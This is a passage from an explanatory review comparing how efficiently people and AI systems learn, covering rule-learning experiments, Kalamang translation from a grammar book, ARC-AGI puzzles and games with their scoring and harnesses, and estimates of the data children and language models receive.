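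Repeating the same few examples can stop a learner from finding a rule, even if the learner answers the training questions correctly. The experiment compares what people and transformers had learned by the end, so it is weak evidence about which learns from fewer examples. Transformers with only two layers may also behave differently from large language models.

### Searching for short programs

If people find rules by looking for a short description that fits, a program that searches for short programs should be able to imitate them. Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, tested this with rules that turn one list of numbers into another. One rule writes each number twice, so [1, 3, 9, 7] becomes [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7], and nearly everyone worked it out within three examples. A harder rule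 gives the third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers, so [7, 9, 0, 2, 6, 8, 3, 4, 6] becomes [0, 9, 7, 4, 6, 3]. About half the participants never worked it out, and the others usually needed three to five examples.

The analysis covers 389 people and 100 rules. Each person attempted ten rules, with 11 examples of each, and had to type the whole output list before seeing the correct one. Earlier examples stayed on the screen. On average people got 52% of the lists exactly right, while a blind guess would almost never succeed. For 54 of the 100 rules, at least half of the people who tried had learned the rule within eight examples. Programming experience made little difference. People with none got 49% right and those with a lot got 53%.

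Rule and colleagues compared people with several programs that search for a rule. One, Fleet, repeatedly makes a random change to its current candidate and usually keeps changes that improve it. It matched people when it could take 500,000 steps per example, but fell far behind with 5,000. Their own program, MPL, can also take steps that revise a whole candidate at once. It can produce the harder rule above in two steps, by storing all the examples as they are, then comparing them and replacing whatever differs with a variable. MPL came close to people with 5,000 steps per example, and even with 20 it learned at a rate within the human range. Three-quarters of people's answers took less than 30 seconds, or fewer than 30 to 60 steps if a mental step takes between half a second and a second.

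Neural networks did worse than most people. A network trained for three days on about 1.6 million random programs scored no better than people at the 25th percentile. Codex, an early OpenAI language model for writing code, learned about as many rules as people at the 25th percentile when given the examples in its input. Codex is several generations old, so this result is a poor guide to how well current language models learn from examples in their input.

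MPL succeeded partly because Rule and colleagues gave it steps that suit lists and tested it on rules that its small programming language can express. When a rule required repeating an operation along a list of any length, MPL found a proper solution in only 34% of runs, compared with 97% for other rules. People did well at several of these tasks, including reversing a list and adding up its numbers. MPL's results are therefore better evidence that a good set of steps can make search fast than that people use those particular steps.

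People can also shorten later searches by keeping useful parts of earlier solutions. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) had 60 adults build a series of black-and-white patterns from simple shapes and seven operations, such as adding two shapes together or reflecting one. They could save anything they built as a "helper" and use it in later patterns. People needed about four steps per pattern with their helpers, whereas building from the basic shapes would have taken about nine.

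In the first experiment, which had 14 patterns, each new pattern extended an earlier one. People saved nearly the best possible helpers, and so did a program that chose helpers to shorten its solutions to the patterns it had already built. In the second experiment, the 16 patterns came in groups of four with a common hidden part. People did better than both the program and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model that wrote its solutions as Python code. Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people choose helpers with future tasks in mind.

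This conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. The researchers judged people by the helpers that the group saved most often, and 30 people as a group may choose better than any one of them. They also didn't build a model that predicts future patterns, so they could only show that the other explanations fall short. They ran GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting, which they chose as the least capable version that could complete the patterns. It solved the patterns, so it fell short in which helpers it saved.

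### Fine-tuning and in-context learning

Unlike the networks trained from scratch, a pretrained language model starts with something like a person's general knowledge, and it can learn new material by fine-tuning or by reading it in context. Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, compared both methods with people on the same material, an invented ranking of five famous Americans by their skill at chess. The ranking is arbitrary, but a learner who knows it can answer many further questions by applying ordinary rules about comparisons.

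Learners judged statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein", as true or false, and then saw the correct answer. There were eight statements, which always named the two people in the same order, and learners went through all eight repeatedly. The test then turned the pairs round, as in "Einstein is worse than Lincoln", and asked about people who were further apart in the ranking. Seventy-two people took part, with 20 rounds each. The models were DeepSeek 67B Chat and two versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. These are the average numbers of rounds and exposures needed to pass 90% on the statements being learned:

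| Learner | Rounds | Exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Models, in context | 2 | 16 |
| People | 10 | 80 |
| Models, fine-tuned | 35 | 280 |

After enough fine-tuning, the models recalled all eight statements perfectly, but they scored at chance on the turned-round statements. On the whole test they got 79% right when Einstein ranked above Presley and 73% when Presley ranked above Einstein, a ranking most people would find surprising. People got 90% and 86%, even though they remembered the original statements slightly less well. Models with the statements in their input did better than the fine-tuned models, but they did worse than people overall and made more mistakes when the ranking was surprising. Letting them write out their reasoning first did not bring them up to the human level.

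Of the 54 successful people in the analysis, 37 said they had kept the whole ranking in mind during the test, which the models had not done. These 37 scored about ten percentage points higher than the other 17 and answered faster. When Han and McClelland put the ranking into Llama's input as a single line, from best to worst, the model made almost no mistakes. So it could reason from the ranking, but did not assemble it from the separate statements without help.

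The order of the three learners is probably more reliable than the exact figures. The speed of fine-tuning depends on settings such as how much each exposure changes the weights, and Han and McClelland tried only a few combinations. They excluded the 18 people who had not learned the original statements well enough, while every fine-tuning run met that standard. The in-context models also had all the statements in their prompts during the test, whereas people had to remember them. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and more recent ones might well combine the statements by themselves.

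### Learning to translate from one grammar book

Testing a model on a whole language demands much more of in-context learning. Kalamang, a Papuan language, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet, so a model cannot have learned much of it in pretraining. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could translate Kalamang after reading the materials a linguist had produced. The test is usually called MTOB (Machine Translation from One Book).

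The materials include a full grammar of Kalamang, a word list and 375 sentences with English translations, according to *Cartridges* (2025), which uses the same test. Models that accept only limited input can read a selection of about 50,000 tokens, which contains an overview chapter, a table of the parts that make up Kalamang words, and the complete word list. A longer selection of about 100,000 tokens contains the grammar chapters that matter most for translation.

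Tanzer and colleagues compared the models with one person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials. They scored translations from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of letters they shared with a reference translation. The best models scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 translating into Kalamang, while the person scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could read the whole grammar at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person. The models did this after a single reading of material that a human learner would have to study at length. The main weaknesses are that the comparison includes only one person and that a translation can gain points for overlapping letters even when its meaning is wrong.

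It is also unclear how much grammar the models learned. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock and colleagues (2025) separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and found that almost all of the improvement came from the examples. They also fine-tuned a small, conventional translation model on the examples, and it translated about as well as a language model with the book in its input. Fine-tuning is therefore not always weaker than putting the material in the input, at least when the new cases closely resemble the examples.

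Researchers have since used the test to study ways of storing the content of a text in a model's weights. *SIEVE* (2026) divides the Kalamang materials into groups of word translations, individual grammar rules and example sentences. The grammar rules are abstract, but most entries in the word list are arbitrary facts. A model with the list in its input can look up each word as needed, while a person has to memorise the words or keep going back to the page. A good translation score is therefore evidence of both fast access to new facts and learning new rules, and the results of Aycock and colleagues suggest that the explanations of the rules contributed little.

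## Unfamiliar puzzles and games: the ARC tests

Most experiments described so far compared learners that started with different knowledge. In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published a definition of intelligence that takes these differences into account, and a test based on it.

Chollet's paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience, and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the test. On this view, skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough practice data or by programming a solution into the system. In the mathematical version, a learner's score on a task is roughly the skill it reaches times the difficulty of the generalisation, divided by the sum of its priors and experience.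 If two learners reach the same skill, the one that knew less beforehand and saw less evidence scores higher.

Nobody can compute this number for a person or a language model, because that would require measuring everything relevant that they already know. Chollet's test instead tries to give every learner the same priors and experience, then measures skill.

### Puzzles with a few examples

Chollet called the test the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and it is now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has its own rule, shown in a few pairs of coloured grids, one before a change and one after, so a solver gets very little experience of any rule. To limit the role of priors, the puzzles draw only on core knowledge, which people seem to have from very early in life, such as that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, describes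 this design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

One public puzzle has green cells on a black background. In the first pair, six green cells form two overlapping diamonds, and the black cell at the centre of each diamond turns yellow. That pair fits several rules, including "a black cell turns yellow if it has green on all four sides" and "fill in every area that green encloses". Later pairs include larger loops, whose insides turn yellow, and outlines with a gap, whose insides stay black, so only the second rule fits all the pairs. The solver then gets a new grid and has to get every cell of the output right. As in the number game, a few examples are enough, here because most people notice an enclosed area without being told to look for one.

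ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in each puzzle. The human scores below come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The latest machine scores, both achieved by OpenAI's GPT-6.2, come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time a person needs | 30 seconds | 300 seconds |
| People | 97% and 98% (two testers) | At least two testers solved each puzzle |
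| Winner of the first competition | about 20% (2020) | 24% (2025) |
| Best model, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

Some of this progress may come from practice. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning, until millions of puzzles cover nearly everything the hidden test might contain. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is that Gemini 3, a Google model, wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which are ARC's numbers for these colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colour code. This is good evidence that the training data contained ARC material, but it doesn't show how much the material raised the score. If the effect was large, the test no longer controls for experience.

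### Games without instructions

The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and replaced the static puzzles with 135 small games. Of these, 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" and used to test commercial models, and 55 are fully private and used for a yearly competition. Earlier networks practised on Atari games for hundreds of hours, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3 first sees each game during the test.

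The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. A model is told in its prompt only that it is playing a game and should try to win, and the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what it has learned.

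The designers judged that two games shared too many rules if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put end to end. This test of description length makes it hard for a player to carry a solution from one game to another. Programs also played each game at random for a million steps, and were not supposed to solve any level after the tutorial.

The public game tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols, spread over nine levels. New players don't know that it is a maze. They could identify their own piece by pressing a key and seeing which shape moves, and a press that changes nothing would suggest a wall. That is enough to start finding a route. They then have to work out what happens when they meet a guard, and later predict where a patrol will be several turns ahead. Nine of the 13 people who tried tu93 completed all its levels.

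### What people did

The foundation recruited 486 members of the public for 90-minute sessions in San Francisco to try 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game once, with about 20 minutes per game. Participants received $115 to $140 for the session and $5 for each game they solved. A game could enter the test only if at least two people solved every level on their first attempt.

The foundation therefore describes the test as 100% solvable by humans, which is true but easy to misread as meaning that everyone solves every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists all 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of 14 solved another. The public games are easier than the rest.

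### How the score works

Action efficiency is how many moves a player needs to solve an unfamiliar game, compared with people. An action is a move that the game receives. Reasoning, running a program and other internal steps don't count. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the model took, the level's score is

*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²).

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 would score 1%. Squaring the ratio penalises players that try everything until something works. In practice, the foundation stops a model on any level once it has used five times the baseline, so a finished level earns at least 4% and an unfinished one earns nothing.

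A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. A model that completes the first three levels of a five-level game in the baseline number of actions and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it had used twice as many actions on each of those levels, it would score 10%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the total score is the average over all games.

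The foundation at first used the second-best person on each level as the baseline. In April 2026 it switched to the median person and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. It did so because an unlucky early choice in at least one level could put the lowest number of moves out of reach, however well the player did afterwards. The 100% cap also meant that one slightly weak level kept even an excellent player below a perfect total. Together the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

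To find the "median person" on a level, ARC Prize ranks only the people who completed it and, when their number is even, takes the slower of the middle two. Leaving out people who got stuck makes the baseline harder to beat than a typical player would be. But on the last level of the game that two of 14 people solved, the baseline is the slower of those two. With so few people, the baseline for any one hard level is rough.

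A model can also get a perfect total without beating the baseline on every level. In a five-level game, a model that scores 115% on each of the first four levels could use about 20% more actions than the median person on the last and still get 100%.

### Results from March to November 2026

At launch, the best of four frontier models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% and 0.18% for those two later models. A small network that learned which actions change the screen had scored 12.58% in a 2025 preview contest on a few of the games, mainly by trying many moves. Newer models' scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and in early September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how ARC Prize ran it.

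The foundation uses two harnesses, which are the programs that pass the game to the model and control what the model remembers. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features provided by the company that made the model. The newest scores for each harness come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

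| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model "saturates" the test. News coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the two scores come from different setups. Under the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large gain.

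ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares people with Astra run through the Provider Adapter at its highest reasoning setting, where it scored 98.6%. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. The baseline is the median person, who is easier to beat than the second-best person, the original standard, but using about half as many actions leaves some margin. The foundation had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines, because a model might solve a game and still need far more exploration. Instead, it found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

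### Why the two setups differ so much

OpenAI investigated the setups in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse than the company expected. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems. One was that the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes on them, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn.

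The setup also deleted the oldest messages when the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold only about 40 grids, but a later level of a game can take 50 actions. The models learn each game only from the context, so they can't use a message once it is deleted.

OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and, when the conversation grew too long, the software summarised the older part instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

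Astra's results fit this explanation. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% with reasoning switched off and at most 99.9% at any setting. Under the standard setup, it scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than on the low reasoning setting (17.5%), probably because a model that can't reason in private puts more of its thinking into the notes, which the standard setup keeps.

Constantin's headline is overstated, because the Provider Adapter preserves what the model has worked out for itself and adds no knowledge of the games. Sol had much the same help and got only 38.3% on easier games. The Provider Adapter is also closer to the human testers' conditions, since they kept their own thoughts from one move to the next. The standard setup is more useful for comparing different companies' models, and it also tests how well a model can pick out what it will need to remember.

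Other harnesses do build in human ideas about the games. Researchers at Duke University developed one while looking at three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, tr87, but left it at 0.0% on bp35. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened, and use it to plan. They ran a second model on any game where the first scored below 80 and kept the better result, so their 99% doesn't measure first attempts alone.

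### How Astra wrote down the rules

Astra wrote unusually compact notes, in a notation it invented as it played. In the game s5i5, the player clicks on controls that lengthen, shorten and rotate coloured parts. Astra referred to the parts by colour number and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Other notes listed where to click for each operation, or the current level and the length of each part. In another game, it recorded the turn number, its position, whether it was carrying anything, and which way it was facing.

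Writing out one full screen takes 16,384 bits, since each of the 4,096 cells has one of 16 colours. The plan quoted above takes about 320 bits in ordinary text. It left out nearly everything on the screen and kept what affected the next moves. Under the standard setup, Astra kept only such notes from its thinking between moves, so they had to contain much of what it had learned about the rules. Only four of the 11 people who tried s5i5 finished it.

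The foundation also let Astra write and run programs in a separate test. In the game tu93, it first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then one for the rules of combat, then one for the patrols. A fourth program compared the predictions with what the game did. The test shows what the model can do with tools, but its results are a poor basis for comparison with people, who had neither a computer nor a scratch pad.

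A much smaller system can work in a similar way. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built an agent on a freely available model. The agent tests guesses with short runs of moves and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and those it has ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the public ranking of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, running for nine hours on a single graphics card.

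### What the number of actions measures

Counting actions doesn't measure how much a player thinks. Chollet's definition doesn't count thinking either, since it divides by priors and experience and not by computation, which is reasonable for a measure of sample efficiency. But thinking can replace experience, because a player who can work through a hundred moves in their head doesn't have to try them on the screen.

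The human testers had good reason to do less of this than Astra. They earned $5 for each game they solved and nothing for saving moves, and their time was limited, so it often made more sense to try something than to think about it first. The models didn't know that the number of moves affected their score either, but they had no time limit. People told to use as few moves as possible might have done considerably better.

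The count also combines the moves a player makes to find out the rules with those it makes to carry out a plan, and the player learns the rules only from the first kind. Astra may use half as many actions as people mainly because it plans better once it knows the rules, and the published averages can't separate the two kinds of move. The result is strong evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar rules from no more interaction than people typically need, and weaker evidence that it learns them from half as much.

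GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The foundation paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so Astra cost about 27 times as much. The foundation also estimates that a brain uses 0.067 cents of electricity on one game, but comparing Astra's cost with that figure exaggerates the gap, because a model's price includes the computers and the company's profit. Spending more on reasoning with the Provider Adapter did not make Astra learn faster, as its score stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting.

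### Whether the priors are really equal

Nobody can limit what a player already knows to core knowledge. The adult testers had probably played video games, and the models have read a vast amount about them. Developers could also train models on invented games that resemble ARC's, just as they could with the puzzles. The foundation's main defence is that the rules of the private games hardly overlap with those of the public ones. This makes it unlikely that Astra just remembered solutions, but general practice with small grid games might still have helped. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) complains that outsiders know little about how the system works, which is a serious gap when judging whether it did.

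People have the advantage of seeing a picture in which objects stand out at once, while the models receive each screen as text. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this matters for the static puzzles. Its vision network, trained only on ARC puzzles presented as images, solved 60.4% of ARC-AGI-1. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, took an hour and a half to train a small transformer from scratch on the puzzles as sequences of tokens. The two networks differ in too many ways to show exactly how much vision contributes, but both show that a network can learn much of what ARC-AGI-1 requires from about a thousand puzzles, without any knowledge of the wider world.

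Better memory helped models in the games much more than it would have if visual priors were the main obstacle. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on tr87 in one test and 97.1% in another, reading the same text both times. The foundation concludes that neither perception nor the text format was holding models back. The evidence supports this for some games, but scores on bp35 remained at zero, and that game could have been hard to read as text.

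### Closed games and open tasks

The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra has general intelligence, and it lists the test's limits: the games are small, their rules never change, the same move in the same state always has the same result, and each game has a definite way to win. A player can therefore trust a rule after very few observations. If a rule held only 80% of the time, one failure would not disprove it, and any learner would need more evidence.

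Marcus has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He takes Astra's notation as support for that view but doubts that the ability will carry over to open-ended tasks. Some evidence supports his doubt. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on everyday tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Those tasks differ from the games in many ways besides being open-ended, so the result doesn't show that slow learning caused the models to fall short. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a player to invent new ideas.

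## How much data a person and a language model receive in total

GPT-6 Astra learned most of the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than the median person, but it had already trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Estimates of how much more differ by a factor of thousands, mainly because people disagree about what counts as a person's data.

### Words

Someone who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day takes in about 210 million words by the age of 18, which *The data black hole at the center of AI* rounds to 200 million. According to figures published by developers of open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 each trained on about 15 trillion tokens, Alibaba's Qwen 3 on 36 trillion, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. These models therefore trained on 75,000 to 200,000 times as many tokens as a person receives words by 18. Two hundred million words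 is about 270 million tokens, so counting both in tokens lowers the ratio by about a quarter.

The essay's own figure of nearly a million assumes that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 200 trillion tokens would have received a million times as much as the person. The figure could be right, but it rests on a guess, because the leading companies don't publish these totals.

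The number of words a person receives is also uncertain. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that children receive between 100,000 and a million words a month, with a rough upper limit of 30 to 40 million by the age of three. If those monthly rates lasted until 18, the total would be between 22 million and 216 million words. So 200 million is near the top of the range for speech alone, though reading and school add to the total.

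The best direct measurements come from Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026), in *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*. They recorded video and audio in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) report that a child in one of these homes, called Coral, was surrounded by about 10 million words a year. At 13 waking hours a day, that is about 2,100 words an hour, very close to the essay's assumption. However, Coral's home was talkative, and the count includes speech between adults.

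The ratio also depends on the person's age. These figures use 30 million words at age three, 100 million at 12 and 200 million at 18:

| Person | Ratio to a 15-trillion-token model | Ratio to a 40-trillion-token model |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year-old | 500,000 | 1.3 million |
| 12-year-old | 150,000 | 400,000 |
| 18-year-old | 75,000 | 200,000 |

None of these ratios measures sample efficiency, because the learners end up knowing different things. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens knows some law, chemistry and medicine in dozens of languages, and much of its training text went towards learning rarely mentioned facts, while a three-year-old has learned the basics of one language. The ratios therefore overstate how much more text a machine needs than a child to learn the same things.

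### What the senses add

Children also see, hear and touch things while they learn words. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a 2024 talk at Harvard that a child therefore receives more data than a language model. He estimated that two million optic nerve fibres each carry 10 bytes per second, which adds up to about 1.15 million gigabytes over the 16,000 hours a child is awake by the age of four. A language model trained on ten trillion tokens, at two bytes each, receives 20,000 gigabytes, so the child has received more than 50 times as much.

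The weakest number here is the 10 bytes (80 bits) per fibre. Koch and colleagues measured signals from guinea pigs' retinas in 2006 and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second. Since a retina has about a million fibres, that is 10 bits per fibre. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene, so the second adds perhaps 20% and doesn't double the total. The text side needs correcting too, because corpora have grown to 40 trillion tokens. But English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so a token of four characters carries about four bits, not the 16 used to store it. The table extends both calculations to the age of 12:

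| | LeCun's assumptions | Corrected assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Signal per optic nerve fibre | 80 bits per second | 10 bits per second |
| Effect of the second eye | Doubles the input | Adds 20% |
| Visual input by age 12 | 3.5 million gigabytes | 300,000 gigabytes |
| Text corpus | 20,000 gigabytes (10 trillion tokens) | 20,000 gigabytes (40 trillion tokens) |
| Ratio of sight to text | about 170 | about 15 |

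On the corrected figures, a 12-year-old has still received about 15 times as much information as the text corpus contains. But these figures exclude the predictable part of the text and include most of the predictable part of what the child sees. A child spends years looking at the same rooms and faces. If only a fifteenth of the signal from the eyes is new, the two amounts are about equal.

*The data black hole at the center of AI* puts all of a person's sensory data up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, hundreds of times less than a large text corpus. If a model used 250 tokens to represent each second of sight, 200 million waking seconds would come to a similar figure, 50 billion tokens. The corrected estimate in the table, at four bits per token, would be about 600 trillion tokens. The 50 billion and 600 trillion figures describe the same 12 years but differ by a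 factor of more than 10,000, because nobody knows how much of what the eye sends to the brain is useful for learning. Recent models have also trained on images and video, which a comparison with text alone leaves out.

People born blind provide better evidence than either calculation. Sight probably accounts for more than 99% of the data that reaches a sighted person's brain, yet people who never receive it have normal general intelligence. They don't need far more words or years of experience than sighted people to learn the same things, as they would if the amount of sensory data were what made people learn quickly. However, they still have touch, hearing and movement, and can act on the world to find things out.

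The essay makes the same argument about deaf people, and adds that those who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. The claim about words is less convincing, because signed conversation is also language and can be as rich as speech. Deaf children who have no accessible language in their early years often have lasting difficulty with language, so people need some minimum amount of it, even though they can do without most sensory data.

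### What evolution adds

Evolution is sometimes called the human equivalent of pretraining, because natural selection shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. Any information from evolution has to reach each child through the genome, which has about 3 billion base pairs. Each base pair is one of four kinds and so holds two bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. The essay's figure of 3 gigabytes corresponds to a full byte for every base pair. Only 1% to 2% of the genome codes for proteins, and much of it has no known function.

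The brain has between 100 trillion and 150 trillion connections between nerve cells, so the genome has at most one bit for every 17,000 of them. It can't specify the strength of each connection, as a file of weights does for a neural network. A model with 5 trillion parameters, the essay's guess for a leading model, takes up 5,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, more than 6,000 times the size of the genome. So people can't be born with anything like a trained model's weights, and most of what adults know must come from their own lives.

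The genome could still hold very useful priors, because a rule takes far fewer bits than a set of weights. Six billion bits could hold 300 million rules of 20 bits each. An inborn tendency to see the world as separate objects, or to expect a new noun to name a shape, could fit easily. Short instructions can also produce large structures. For example, a few hundred lines of code can train a network with trillions of weights. The essay compares the genome to such code and suggests that evolution found good learning settings and loss functions, which measure the error a learner tries to reduce.

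Counted the same way as the text corpus, the 200 million words a person meets by adulthood contain about a billion bits, so the genome could hold several times as much information. Most of the genome's useful content is for building a body, though, and many genes that work in the brain do the same job in other animals. The calculation shows only that evolution could have supplied a large share of what people need for learning language.

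### Language models on a child's word count

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by giving a machine the same amount of data as a child. In the BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, they train language models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters by age 12, or on at most 10 million. Much of the text is transcribed speech or simple writing. One of the tests gives a model two sentences, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one.

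According to the organisers, the best entries in the first round outscored models trained on trillions of words. This is strong evidence that a network can learn most of the grammar in such tests from as much text as a person receives, so the ratio of 75,000 or more doesn't apply to grammar. The scores aren't evidence that the entries knew as much about the world as the larger models or could hold a conversation.

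In the second round, in 2024, entries that used more computation tended to score higher, so researchers were partly making up for missing data with larger networks or more passes over the same text. The winner was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. The organisers also offered a version with images as well as text, but no entry beat their baseline models, so adding pictures is not an easy way to get a child's efficiency, at least with current methods. Teaching the easy material first, as many people assume parents do, has also brought little or no improvement, and Frank points out that parents don't usually match their speech closely to a child's level.

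Models trained on a toddler's amount of data do worse when they have to produce language. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article of 24 August 2026, in which Frank says that toddlers start producing sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words. "If you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, you get a nonsense generator," Frank told the magazine. GPT-2 is an OpenAI design from 2019, and the best BabyLM entries used newer designs, so his remark is better evidence about ordinary training than about what any network could do.

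### Children speed up

Frank's study suggests that part of the gap develops during childhood. It uses parents' reports of the words said by 1,841 children aged eight to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In Frank's statistical model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to the child's age raised to a power, κ (kappa). If κ were 1, each hour of speech would add the same amount of evidence, and the odds would double when the child's age doubled. The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, so doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by at least 1,500.

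Frank then trained GPT-2 networks from scratch on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. For these networks κ was about 1. They learned from each new batch of words at the same proportional rate, while children needed fewer and fewer exposures per word. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a few years later may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a handful of times. The colour-word studies fit this pattern, since the slowest learners were the children who knew no colour words.

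Children's word learning may speed up because they use the words and grammar they already know to work out new words, or because their memory and speed of processing mature. A network might also be able to learn from what it already knows, but it has no equivalent of a brain that is still growing. Some of the acceleration may instead reflect better pronunciation, because parents reported the words children said, and a two-year-old can pronounce far more words than a one-year-old. Frank acknowledges this and calls for direct tests of vocabulary.

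### One model for each child

In a study published in *Science* in November 2026, Raviv and colleagues reached a more favourable result for machines. They trained a separate network on the speech recorded around each of eight children, between 6 million and 27 million words per child. Each network started with random weights and no knowledge of sounds or words, and received the speech in the order the child had heard it. One part of the network learned to divide speech into short units of sound, and another learned to predict the next unit. The researchers counted a word as learned once the network had confidently predicted its sounds 15 times.

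After about 15 months of a child's speech, Coral's network could tell apart 38 of the 39 English speech sounds in the test. By 24 months it had learned nearly all of the 649 words on a standard checklist, at about the same pace as Coral. Across the eight children, the networks reached each stage of vocabulary growth within an average of 22 days of the child. This match in timing is partly a result of the design, because the researchers set the second part of the network to learn slowly at first and faster later, and adjusted the learning rate and two other settings separately for each child. It therefore doesn't clearly contradict Frank's finding that networks don't accelerate. The stronger finding is that a network can learn the sound patterns of thousands of words from the speech in one home.

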